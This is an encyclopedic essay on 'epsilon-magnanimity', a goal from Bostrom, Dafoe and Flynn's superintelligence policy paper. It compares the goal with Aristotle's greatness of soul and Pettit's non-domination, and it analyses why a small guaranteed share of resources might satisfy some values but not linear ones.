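# Magnanimity as a policy goal for those who gain from superintelligence

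## The proposal and the paper it comes from

Epsilon-magnanimity is a proposed goal for public policy in a world that superintelligence has made extremely rich. Superintelligence here means general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities and could bring revolutionary advances in technology and the economy. The proposal is that such a world should reserve at least a small share of its resources for things that some people value and that it could easily afford, such as a basic income for every person or help for wild animals. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) proposed it as one item on a list of twelve in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

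By the paper's definition, the world reaches the goal when it satisfies a wide range of "resource-satiable values" as soon as it can do so "using a minute fraction of total resources". A value is resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it almost fully, so that more adds little. The wish that nobody go hungry qualifies, but the wish for as many sculptures as the universe has room for does not. Mathematicians write epsilon for a very small positive quantity, and the prefix signals that the share may be tiny but must be more than zero. "Magnanimity" has its modern sense of generosity from a position of strength. The word's older history goes back to Aristotle, whom the paper does not cite.

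Bostrom and colleagues restrict the goal to values that meet little objection apart from their cost, and they add in their discussion that a value needs at least a little support and no direct opposition. Someone's wish that a rival religion disappear would not qualify, even if it cost almost nothing to grant. The range is still broad, and they mention basic welfare and income guarantees for all human individuals, community goods, ethical ideals, and "aesthetic or sentimental projects". A footnote adds nonhuman animals, including wildlife, whose suffering a rich enough civilisation could reduce.

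In 2018, all three authors listed their affiliation as the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the institute. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has sold over 250,000 copies, according to the University of Oxford's case study *AI*. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the governance program. Carrick Flynn, who trained in law at Yale, was its founding assistant director, according to the profile *Carrick Flynn* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he later worked. Dafoe has since moved to Google DeepMind, where GovAI, the successor to the Oxford program, lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. Google DeepMind could itself become a beneficiary, meaning a person, firm, state or AI that ends up controlling a large share of the wealth or power superintelligence creates.

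The paper changed a good deal before publication. An early text, version 3.4 (2016), was titled *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. Its abstract already describes the basic method of identifying what is distinctive about the transition to machine intelligence and deriving from that the considerations that deserve extra weight. Ben Pace compared this text with the 2018 revision in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. He found that the revision had a rewritten opening and added the "vector field" of the later title, which the earlier text had only touched on. He also found that a section on how decisions get made had been renamed and its one goal, "Responsibility and wisdom", split into three. Pace lists no change to the goals on sharing wealth, though he did not compare the two texts section by section. The final version appeared as a chapter,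 *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (2020), in S. Matthew Liao's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

Much of the argument rests on assumptions. Bostrom and colleagues suppose that superintelligence arrives this century and that cheap machines can then do almost all human work, including scientific research, except where people want a good precisely because a human made it. They also suppose that early systems may quickly build better ones and that economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. They say they do not offer sufficient evidence for any of this, and they invite readers who reject it to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. They do cite surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060. Those surveys are now old, but the case for epsilon-magnanimity depends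 much more on whether the wealth arrives than on when.

### The vector field approach

Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift a person's policy views, whatever those views were to begin with. They neither defend nor assume a moral or political standard, because proposals for dividing wealth usually start from a theory of justice, and people who reject the theory reject the proposal. Their approach is modeled on a vector field, which in mathematics puts an arrow at every point of a space, much as a weather map shows the wind at each place. Here the points are moral and political positions, and each arrow shows which way the new circumstances should shift the views of someone who holds that position.

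The schema uses economic equality as its example. Let X be the emphasis a person thinks states should now give to equality, and let Y be the special circumstances around the arrival of superintelligence. The claim then takes the form that, whatever your X, in circumstances Y you should want states to give equality the emphasis f_Y(X). In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount, so f_Y(X) = X + c. A socialist and a libertarian would then both shift by c, and neither would have to give up their starting point. The function can also be more complicated. Some kinds of inequality might stop mattering under Y while others begin to matter more, in which case both people should revise what they mean by equality as well as how much weight they give it.

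The method works only if f follows some pattern. If superintelligence had different and unrelated implications for every ideology, f would be, in the authors' words, "nothing more than a lookup table", with a separate entry for each position and no general lesson. Policy analysts would again have to defend or assume a single standard, or work through the standards one at a time. Pace describes the condition as facts mattering separately from values. A commenter on his notes rightly objected that the condition is stronger than that, because facts have to matter in a *shared* way. If one person cares about material consumption and another about dignity and relationships, the same fact may matter to both without pushing them in the same direction.

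Bostrom and colleagues also exclude patterns that nobody would want as general advice. For example, if the new circumstances gave actor A more reason than usual to harm B, and B more reason to harm A, the resulting advice would be for everybody to attack each other more. Their list therefore covers only the shifts in incentives that many parties could welcome together, so it isn't a guide to how superintelligence will change people's incentives overall.

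Epsilon-magnanimity fits the schema, but its effect jumps at zero. Let X be the weight an actor gives to some inexpensive value. Under extreme wealth, almost any X above zero has the same result, because even a faint preference is enough to fund that value fully. An X of zero produces nothing, however rich the actor becomes. The arrows are therefore long for people who care a little and missing for people who do not care at all, which makes the method less neutral between starting points than it looked in the equality example.

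What the approach yields is a set of desiderata, meaning desirable properties by which to judge policy proposals. They are not policies themselves. The authors leave concrete proposals to later research and expect that these would have to differ from one actor to the next. They sort the desiderata into four groups:

- Efficiency concerns the size of the pie. It includes AI safety, steady and reasonably fast progress, and the ability to head off catastrophic failures of global coordination.
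- Allocation concerns who gets what.
- Population concerns the creation of new beings, especially digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests of their own.
- Process concerns how decisions get made, and whether the people making them have the wisdom, technical understanding and speed that the situation demands.

### Universal benefit, continuity and the veil of ignorance

Epsilon-magnanimity belongs to the allocation group, along with universal benefit and continuity. These three rest on different reasons, which affect how much a beneficiary should give and to whom. They are easy to confuse because one regular payment to every human being could serve more than one of them.

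Bostrom and colleagues treat universal benefit as compensation, because whoever builds superintelligence exposes everyone else to the risk that it goes badly wrong, up to and including human extinction. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She bears her share of the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness gives her a claim to a commensurate share of the gains if things turn out well. Everyone else alive at the time of the transition has the same claim. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk, in proportion to the probable harm. The principle has most force where nobody could compensate for the damage afterwards, because the victim would be dead or the culprit would lack the money and insurance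 to pay. They also warn that many risky activities, such as experiments and inventions, benefit outsiders, and that a rule that charged for the possible harm without crediting the benefits might create worse incentives than no rule at all.

The girl's claim, then, does not depend on anyone feeling generous or on the world becoming so rich that paying her is trivial. Nothing in the principle keeps the sum small, since fair compensation for a real chance of extinction might be far more than epsilon. In other respects epsilon-magnanimity is broader. A person born long after the danger has passed bore none of the risk and so has at best a weak claim to compensation, but a guaranteed income for all human individuals would include that person. An old cathedral cannot be owed compensation, but someone's wish to see it restored is just the sort of inexpensive value that epsilon-magnanimity covers.

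Continuity concerns two ways in which superintelligence might upset the distribution of wealth and power, which Bostrom and colleagues call *concentration* and *permutation*. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequal, with a single owner of everything as the limiting case. Permutation means that a person's future position becomes less correlated with their present one, and in extreme cases the correlation is zero or negative. They predict neither, and claim only that extreme forms of both are more likely with superintelligence than in familiar circumstances. They describe several ways this could happen. Income from capital is less evenly spread than income from wages, so machines that replace labour would widen the gap. The first party to build superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over all others. Rapid technical change could ruin some investors and enrich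 others more or less by luck. A government with automated police and surveillance would no longer need the support of its public, or even of its wider elite, and could keep more of the national output for itself.

A policy path has continuity if it keeps order, leaves institutions stable enough for people to make and rely on agreements, and prevents concentration and permutation from becoming "unnecessarily large". Pace reads this as a wish to sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power, which shows how conservative the goal can sound. The paper partly acknowledges this in a footnote, which notes that a random swap of positions would on average benefit people who start out poor, at the expense of present elites. It replies that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons typically want less inequality, and would gain little satisfaction from seeing a few of the poor trade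 places with the rich.

The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this ignorance is partly real for superintelligence, since nobody is sure when or where it will arrive or who will build it. Most people also benefit less from each extra unit of wealth than from the one before, which makes them averse to gambling with it. It would therefore be in people's general interest to agree in advance on something like insurance, in which the winner shares some of the gains with everyone else.

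They extend the argument from wealth to power. Most people, they suggest, would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give the same expected number of lives (0.1 × 10 = 1), so anyone who prefers the certain one must value power over ten lives less than ten times as much as power over one. A scheme chosen behind the veil should therefore leave individuals a decent degree of control over their own lives, for instance through some guaranteed power or inalienable rights. This goes beyond an income guarantee, since someone living comfortably on a pension from an all-powerful ruler would still lack that control.

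The insurance argument also weakens over time. It appeals to people who do not know whether they will win, and the authors concede that some places already look likelier to win than others. As the likely winner becomes clearer, the leader has less reason to buy insurance. Epsilon-magnanimity does not depend on this uncertainty, because an actor who knows it has won can still satisfy a value that requires giving up almost nothing.

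### Outcomes, character and digital minds

The magnanimity desideratum describes how the world turns out, although in ordinary speech magnanimity is a quality of persons. Bostrom and colleagues contrast their process goals with the other groups of goals, which concern "features of outcomes". A footnote describes two ways an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about. Many actors with different values might shape it, each with enough influence to look after what it cares about, in which case none of them need be generous. Alternatively, at least one extremely powerful actor might be generous enough to provide for the rest.

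Rule by a single generous actor would satisfy epsilon-magnanimity but fit poorly with continuity, which is meant to prevent unnecessary concentration. The paper's own list contains this conflict, because its discussion of efficiency allows that averting a global catastrophe might require a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. If power does end up in one place, for that reason or a worse one, continuity has already largely failed, and a small guaranteed share for everyone else becomes more important.

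The paper includes a separate safeguard for digital minds, mind crime prevention, which it places in the population group. "Mind crime" refers to computations that are wrong in themselves, apart from any effect on the outside world, for example because they contain sentient minds that someone is mistreating. The paper gives several reasons for singling it out. Policymakers are not used to considering the welfare of such beings. A digital mind may run unseen inside a processor, with no face or voice to show distress. It can be unclear what would count as mistreating a mind built very differently from an animal's. Once such minds are cheap to make, a great deal of suffering could occur in very little time, possibly by accident, since developers already generate many artificial agents during training.

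Under epsilon-magnanimity, a value is satisfied only once doing so takes a minute fraction of total resources. Bostrom and colleagues put no such condition on preventing mind crime, the maltreatment of sentient digital minds. They want those who govern advanced AI to avoid or minimise it, and they think the problem may arise well before AI reaches human level, and so before superintelligence could create great wealth.

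## Aristotle's greatness of soul and the modern word

"Magnanimity" is the traditional Latin rendering of the Greek *megalopsychia*, literally "greatness of soul", as Ward notes in *Pride and the Ethics of Aristotle*. Aristotle described this virtue in the fourth century BC. It includes generosity but mainly concerns honour, and a person could have it without owning much.

### The great-souled person

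Aristotle describes greatness of soul most fully in Book IV, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which W. D. Ross translated into English in 1908. Scholars cite the work by the page, column and line of a standard Greek edition, so 1123b2 means page 1123, second column, line 2.

Aristotle defines great-souled people as those who think themselves worthy of great things and are worthy of them (1123b1–2). Vain people claim great things without deserving them, and small-souled people claim less than they deserve (1123b8–11). Aristotle calls people who deserve little and know it temperate rather than great-souled, because greatness of soul requires greatness, much as he thinks beauty requires a good-sized body (1123b5–8). He normally places a virtue midway between too much and too little, but great-souled people are at an extreme in how much they claim and at the mean only in claiming what they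 deserve (1123b13–15). He thinks smallness of soul is both more common and worse than vanity (1125a32–34), since people who underrate themselves hold back even from noble actions.

Great-souled people claim honour, which Aristotle ranks as the greatest external good (1123b20–21). Honour is the prize of virtue, so only people of the highest virtue can deserve the most of it. He therefore calls greatness of soul "a sort of crown of the virtues", which makes the others greater and cannot exist without them (1124a1–3). Wealth and power do not replace virtue. People who have them without virtue tend to become insolent, and they copy the great-souled person's low opinion of others without grounds (1124a26–b6). By this standard, a firm or state could not claim greatness of soul merely because it reached superintelligence first.

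Great-souled people like to confer benefits but are ashamed to receive them, because giving is the mark of a superior and receiving the mark of an inferior (1124b9–10). They repay help with a greater benefit, which leaves the original giver in their debt (1124b11–12). They remember the services they have done and forget those they have received. They ask for almost nothing and help readily (1124b17–18). They are unassuming among ordinary people, since a lofty manner there would be as vulgar as a show of strength against the weak (1124b19–23). They also overlook wrongs (1125a3–5). Aristotle has just remarked that nothing seems great to them, so they have little reason to resent an injury.

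Aristotle discusses giving money earlier in Book IV, under two other virtues. Liberality (IV.1) is the mean with regard to wealth, above all in giving it. Magnificence (IV.2) concerns spending on a grand scale. *Philosophy at the Gymnasium*, a book on Greek ethics and athletics, lists his examples: rich citizens who decorated temples, fitted out warships or paid for religious festivals, and private people who hosted a wedding. Even a beautiful ball or oil flask for a child can count as magnificent (1123a14–16). The book describes two pairs of virtues, each with an everyday and a grand form. Liberality and magnificence deal with money, while an unnamed everyday virtue and greatness of soul deal with honour. Most of what epsilon-magnanimity covers would fall under the pair that deals with money.

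### Whether the portrait is admirable

Many modern readers have disliked this person. Alasdair MacIntyre found the portrait "appalling", and Ross himself thought it exposed a self-absorption in Aristotle's ethics. Curzer (1991), in *Aristotle's Much Maligned Megalopsychos*, collected such complaints and tried to answer each one. Aristotle repeatedly says that great-souled people have every virtue, and Curzer reads the awkward passages to fit that claim. On his reading, their low opinion of others is accurate, and they generally keep it to themselves. They forget a service only after they have repaid it. When they repay too much, they intend to help the benefactor and only foresee that this will leave the benefactor in their debt.

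That last answer is hard to accept, because Aristotle explains the selective memory by saying that this person "wishes to be superior" (1124b14). Curzer's reply to Nancy Sherman is more convincing. She complained that someone who holds back except for a few great deeds (1124b24–26) will neglect everyday kindnesses. He replies that great deeds take time. Founding a library takes far longer than donating a few books, and the founder may have no time left for smaller favours.

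In *Aristotelian Virtue and Its Limitations*, Cordner (1994) argued that Aristotle's modern admirers overlook how much his idea of virtue differs from theirs. He listed qualities that the *Ethics* never mentions, including kindness, compassion and forgiveness. Roger Crisp later gave a more sympathetic reading in a chapter of *The Blackwell Guide to Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*. According to Kraut's (2006) introduction to that book, Crisp finds in greatness of soul an ideal of moral beauty, or nobility, that fits uncomfortably with modern moral feeling.

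Sarch (2008), in *What's Wrong With Megalopsychia?*, compared the two and sided with Cordner on what Aristotle meant. He treats Crisp's account as practically identical to Curzer's, on which great-souled people have great virtue and know it. Sarch objects that this doesn't explain how greatness of soul could be a "crown" that makes the other virtues greater, because knowing how good they are adds nothing to the courage of people who are already completely courageous. Cordner's account commits Aristotle to claims that may sound unpalatable today, but Sarch thinks they are harmless.

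A third reading takes Socrates as the model. In the *Posterior Analytics* (97b15–25), a work on logic, Aristotle notes that people call two kinds of person great-souled, those who cannot endure an insult, such as Achilles, Ajax and Alcibiades, and those who are indifferent to good and bad luck, such as Socrates and the Spartan commander Lysander. Howland (2002), in *Aristotle's Great-Souled Man*, argues that the true example is Socrates. If so, greatness of soul has very little to do with having money to give away. The readiness to overlook wrongs in IV.3 suits Socrates better than it suits Achilles. So does the claim to honour, since he proposed, after the jury found him guilty, that Athens feed him for life at public expense, like an Olympic victor. But Howland also warns against treating Socrates and the figure in IV.3 as the same, and much in the chapter, such as the wish to keep others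 in one's debt, is hard to find in him.

### How the word came to mean generosity

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas had to fit Aristotle's virtue into a religion that prized humility. In a passage that Curzer quotes, he says that humility restrains people from aiming at great things against right reason, while magnanimity urges them towards great things in accord with it. So Aquinas still used the word to mean a well-judged pursuit of greatness. In 1828, Noah Webster's *American Dictionary of the English Language* defined magnanimity as a greatness of mind that meets danger calmly, raises its possessor above revenge and makes that person delight in acts of benevolence.

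Webster's definition shares courage in great danger, readiness to help and indifference to old wrongs with Aristotle's account in Nicomachean Ethics IV.3, but it leaves out the claim to honour. Everyday English has since narrowed the word further, mostly to generosity and forgiveness from someone who has won. Ross translates the Greek word as "pride", which keeps the claim to honour in view, but Curzer objects that pride in the Christian sense is an overestimate of one's own merits, which Aristotle would have called vanity. Howland still sees a link between the ancient and modern senses, in that great-souled people do all they can for the good of the whole, while small-souled people ungenerously hold back.

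### Aristotle and epsilon-magnanimity compared

Aristotle describes a kind of character, whereas epsilon-magnanimity is an outcome. An unpleasant person could help bring it about, while a great-souled person who holds back for great and notable deeds might leave many small wishes unmet. Curzer's excuse about lack of time would not help an owner of superintelligence, who could have machines attend to every small request while giving up almost nothing.

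Aristotle judges liberality relative to the giver's means (1120b7–11), so a poor person who gives little can be more liberal than a rich one who gives a lot. Bostrom and colleagues instead look at what the gift achieves. They say it hardly matters whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its national income or nothing, because the money would change little, while 0.1% from an extremely rich state could be crucial. Aristotle would probably have called someone stingy for giving only a thousandth of a vast fortune. Bostrom and colleagues would welcome more, but their goal sets only a minimum, and it would be odd to praise anyone's character for reaching it.

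Aristotle's virtuous people give because giving is noble, and his great-souled people also enjoy the superiority it brings. Bostrom and colleagues accept much weaker motives, even the wish "to not be a complete jerk", and a future shaped by many actors may need no generous motive at all. But their list of motives also includes "natural expressions of generosity, kindness, and compassion", and Cordner lists two of those three among the things the *Ethics* leaves out.

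Another difficulty is that the great-souled person remembers favours given but forgets favours received. A beneficiary of superintelligence with the same habit would see the compensation they owe under universal benefit as a gift, and would expect gratitude for settling a debt.

The last difference is in who receives. Aristotle's liberal person gives to "the right people" (1120a25), and his magnificent person spends mostly on the gods, the city and guests. In VIII.11 he says there is no friendship or justice towards lifeless things, towards a horse or an ox, or towards a slave as a slave, because the parties have nothing in common (1161b1–3). He allows friendship with a slave as a human being, since there seems to be some justice between any people who can share in law and agreements (1161b5–8). An ox cannot share in these, and the passage means that nobody owes animals anything as a matter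 of justice, though it does not forbid kindness to them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest extending help to "all reachable sentient beings", including wild animals, but an animal still benefits because somebody cares about it. In one of their examples, a social planner will restrict factory farming once society is rich enough, but only if the planner cares at least a tiny bit about animal welfare. Although they say at the outset that a good future should be considerate to beings of all kinds, epsilon-magnanimity gives an animal no claim that would hold if nobody cared about it.

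### Living on a superior's generosity

Aristotle's view of giving looks worse for the recipient. Aristotle treats the person who receives a benefit as the inferior, and he calls it slavish to let one's life revolve around anyone except a friend (1124b31–1125a1). Sarch points out that Thomas Hobbes recognised something similar in *Leviathan*, where he wrote that benefits oblige and called an obligation that one can never repay "perpetual thraldom". An income for everybody, paid by a single enormously rich beneficiary of superintelligence, would be a benefit that recipients could never repay.

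The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997) explains what is wrong with this even if the payments always arrive. Pettit argues that freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in people's choices, that is, without having to take account of their interests and opinions. People can therefore be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. His example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master happens to allow it, so he has good reason to flatter the master, watch his moods and avoid annoying him. Greater kindness makes the slave's life more pleasant but doesn't make him free. People who live on an all-powerful beneficiary's generosity could be in the same position, even with excellent healthcare and a large income.

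Bostrom and colleagues reply in part by calling for "a guaranteed floor" well above zero, which goes further than a habit of generosity. They also use a veil-of-ignorance argument to support guaranteed power or inalienable rights for individuals. They point to wide international agreement that people should have such rights, but note that China has not ratified the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights and the United States has not ratified its counterpart on economic, social and cultural rights.

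The rights should be inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot give them up. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. Someone facing such a system might freely sign away an ordinary right. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an "AI guardian" assigned to protect them had approved the deal. The guardian would offer little protection if the beneficiary also controlled it.

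These safeguards answer much of Pettit's objection, but most of the answer comes from outside epsilon-magnanimity. Its definition covers income and welfare but not power, so a world of well-fed dependants could satisfy it. A guaranteed income reduces some kinds of domination, since a person who can afford to leave a bad employer or a violent partner depends less on them. But it doesn't protect people from whoever pays the income, unless someone else can make the payer continue.

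Pettit describes two remedies for domination: giving the weaker party enough power to resist, and setting up an authority that can restrain the stronger one. Either could work in a future that many actors shape, if they have enough influence to check the richest of them. Under a single generous actor, people would be in the position of Pettit's slave however high the floor was, because it would last only as long as that actor chose to maintain it.

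## Why a small guaranteed share could be enough, and for what

Bostrom and colleagues rest the case for a guaranteed floor on what they call a cornucopia, the vast growth in wealth that superintelligence could bring. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence makes the world enormously richer.
2. Many of the things people value are resource-satiable.
3. Many of those values meet little opposition except over their cost.
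4. So it matters more to avoid a share of zero than to raise the average share.

### The size of the share

A simple division gives the share that a value needs:

share needed = (number of people × cost per person) / total output

If the number of people and the cost per person hold steady, the share of output needed to support everyone shrinks as output grows. In the paper's example, 5% of world output gives everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the income alone would cost $304 trillion a year, which is 5% of about $6 quadrillion ($6,000 trillion). The paper's arithmetic leaves out the healthcare and entertainment.

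World output has grown since then. According to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), it should reach about $126 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, or $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. With a population of roughly 8.3 billion, the sums compare as follows:

| | Paper's figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
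| Cost of $40,000 each | $304 trillion | $332 trillion |
| Output at which that cost is 5% | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion |
| World output, market rates | $81 trillion (2017) | $126 trillion |
| World output, purchasing power parity | $128 trillion (2017) | $223 trillion |
| Growth still needed | about 50 to 75 times | about 30 to 53 times |

Much of the apparent progress is inflation, since $40,000 buys less than it did in 2017. For the income to keep its 2017 purchasing power, output still has to grow about 40 to 65 times, based on the IMF's growth rates. For now, 5% of world output would pay each person only about $760 a year at market exchange rates.

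Growth of that size takes about six doublings. World output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year, or even every month, once computers can run copies of human brains. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

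They also argue that the case for a basic income would be stronger in such a world than it is now. Today the payments would be far smaller, would take a larger percentage of output, and might lead many people to stop working. People stopping work would matter much less if machines did nearly all of it.

Five per cent is still too large to call a "minute fraction". For the same income to cost a thousandth of world output, the economy would have to be about 2,600 times its present size. Bostrom and colleagues think it could eventually grow far larger than that, because self-replicating spacecraft might reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars if no other civilisation is in the way. Even on the lower estimate, giving every living person a star would use less than a hundred-millionth of them.

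However, the cost per person might not hold steady. Someone with an income of $40,000 could easily afford food and medicine but be unable to rent a home in London if far richer people were bidding for the same land. A floor that guarantees particular goods would protect people against this better than a fixed sum of money.

### Why the floor matters more than the average

Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of devoting 20% of all resources to some value and otherwise devotes nothing to it, while plan B always devotes 1%. Plan A devotes 10% on average, ten times as much as plan B. But if 0.5% is enough to satisfy the value and anything beyond that adds almost nothing, plan B satisfies it every time and plan A only half the time.

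The result reverses for a value that could use more resources than either plan might provide, because plan A then delivers ten times as much on average. If meeting part of a need counts in proportion, the two plans are equally good for a value that needs 2% of all resources, since plan B is certain to meet half the need and plan A has a half chance of meeting all of it. Plan B is therefore better only for values that need a small share of the total.

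Bostrom and colleagues describe a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its output on foreign aid would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. It may not matter much whether such a state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10%, but if it gives nothing, widespread poverty continues.

The same holds for their social planner, who cares mostly about what consumers want and slightly about farm animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. At moderate wealth, the planner continues to allow it, though one who cared a lot about animals would already legislate against it. At extravagant wealth, both planners would legislate against it, since cheap meat no longer matters much to anyone's standard of living.

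So far, animals have fared worse as the world has become much richer. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that factory farming did not exist in 1900, yet by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. The planner's tipping point may lie at much greater wealth, but growth can make things worse for animals for a long time before reaching it. Bostrom and colleagues mention that advanced technology should produce meat substitutes good enough to remove the conflict, a solution that depends less on anyone's conscience.

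They say that a future with a guaranteed floor "seems intuitively preferable", and they offer three grounds for the intuition:

- **Current preferences.** Many people alive today would rank such a future higher, especially those whose inexpensive wishes lose out only because resources are scarce.
- **Moral uncertainty.** Powerful actors may be unsure which moral claims are true. Someone who thinks it only 10% likely that wild animals have a claim to help could still decide to help them if it costs next to nothing. One way to handle such doubt is a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability.
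- **Generosity.** Some actors want to be generous, or think they have a duty to be, and so have reason to make sure of the floor.

An actor who is certain of its own values and does not want to give could ignore these arguments. The preferences of people alive today also affect the outcome only while those people have some influence, which is a reason to set up the guaranteed share before the wealth arrives.

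### Values that a small share cannot satisfy

A value is linear if each further unit of resources counts as much as the last, without limit. Some linear values are selfish. Forethought suggests that a person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to their own image. With 1% of all resources, the shrine-builder could build only 1% of the shrines that all resources would allow. Desires that depend on rank are even harder to satisfy. If two rivals each want to own more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

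Linear values cause a bigger problem when the beneficiary holds them. Suppose that a floor for everybody else costs C, that the beneficiary's faint concern for other people makes the floor worth b to them, and that each unit of resources they spend on their main goal is worth w. They will pay for the floor only if

b > w × C

If the main goal has diminishing returns, w falls towards zero as the beneficiary gets richer, and eventually even a tiny b is enough. If the main goal is linear, w never falls, and the inequality does not depend on the beneficiary's total wealth. Someone who wants as many shrines as possible would have to give up the same number to pay for the floor whether they had ten times today's wealth or a million times. A little care from the powerful is therefore enough only if their other wants also have diminishing returns. Forethought expects very rich decision-makers to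 spend most of their resources on whichever want has returns that diminish most slowly, and that want need not be altruistic.

Moral views can be linear too. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the series that includes the Forethought essay, distinguishes bounded views, which cap how good a world can be, from unbounded ones. Total utilitarianism, which adds up all wellbeing, is a typical unbounded view. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

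A view that sets an upper limit on value may still need more than a small share of resources to satisfy it. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small change, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so the view is linear in practice. Other bounded views set separate limits on the value of good things and the badness of bad things, then add the two. In one natural model of this, MacAskill finds that using one resource in 10^22 for bad things is enough to prevent a "mostly-great" future, meaning one at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly reach.

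Bounded views are easy to satisfy only if they limit just the difference that humanity makes, set that limit low, and subtract bad things from good ones before applying it. MacAskill considers this combination rather implausible. But his doubts concern complete theories of what makes a future good, and epsilon-magnanimity can be satiable without one. For example, fulfilling the wish that nobody go hungry takes limited resources, even if the person who holds it is also a total utilitarian.

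### Opposition, trade and threats

Some values forbid what other people do. Someone who wants nobody anywhere to keep animals in cages cannot get this from a 1% share, because it depends on how everyone else uses the other 99%. The rule against values that meet direct opposition protects people from one another's prohibitions, but it also excludes some serious moral demands. It would have excluded the abolition of slavery while slave owners were still fighting it. Factory farming may be an easier case, since most of its defenders want cheap meat rather than caged animals, and substitutes could give them that.

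Majorities can also block wishes that would take few resources to grant, and more wealth would not help the minority whose wishes are blocked. Forethought warns that majorities might ban activities that a minority values highly, and gives the example of rich countries that criminalize distributing MDMA and psychedelic drugs.

Moral trade could settle some of these conflicts. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. Similarly, people with common-sense values could build their utopia in the Milky Way while total utilitarians used all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The group with common-sense values would get its small share by agreement, without relying on anyone's generosity.

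But someone who owns nothing has little to trade once machines can do their work more cheaply and their labour is worth nothing. Trade also does little for two linear views that each want all resources put to a different use. And if only a few people hold power, many moral views may have nobody to bargain for them.

Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. MacAskill considers a case in which parties spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If good and bad things count equally, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points. But the harm outweighs everything good that the other 99% could produce if bad things count a hundred times as much (0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01). Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering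 should therefore care more about limits on what everyone else may do than about a guaranteed share.

Forethought concludes that a small fraction of all resources should go to easily satiable views, because this could give many of them a near-best future and leave almost all resources for other uses. MacAskill notes that the importance of this depends on how one compares bounded views with unbounded ones. Suppose an actor thinks a bounded and an unbounded view are equally likely to be true, and considers giving the bounded one 0.01% of resources. If the best possible future counts as 1 on each view, the unbounded view loses 0.0001 and the bounded view may gain almost 1. But if the best future on the unbounded view counts as a million, that view loses 100, and the gift looks like a mistake. Moral uncertainty therefore supports a guaranteed share only if the actor does not let the view with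 the largest numbers decide everything. A moral parliament meets this condition because it allocates seats by how probable each view is, regardless of how much is at stake on that view.

### Animals and digital minds

The basic-income calculation counts only humans, although Bostrom and colleagues would also help wild animals. Wild animals greatly outnumber people, and nobody knows what it would cost to help each one, so the total could be much larger than for a basic income. It would still be limited, since the Earth can support only so many animals. Apart from the cost, some people who value wild nature for its own sake would not want anyone to stop lions from hunting.

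Digital minds could multiply much faster than humans, because software is easy to copy and their number could grow as quickly as people can build computers to run them. If the number of recipients doubles every time output doubles, and each costs the same to support, the share needed never shrinks. To address this, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who creates a new mind might first have to set aside enough money to support it. They would also allow occasional unfunded minds, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

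In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft of a chapter published in 2021, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a universal basic income to which digital minds have the same claim as humans. If digital minds reproduce rapidly, an equal payment for all would fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment designed to benefit everyone equally would go mostly to minds that are cheap to run, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

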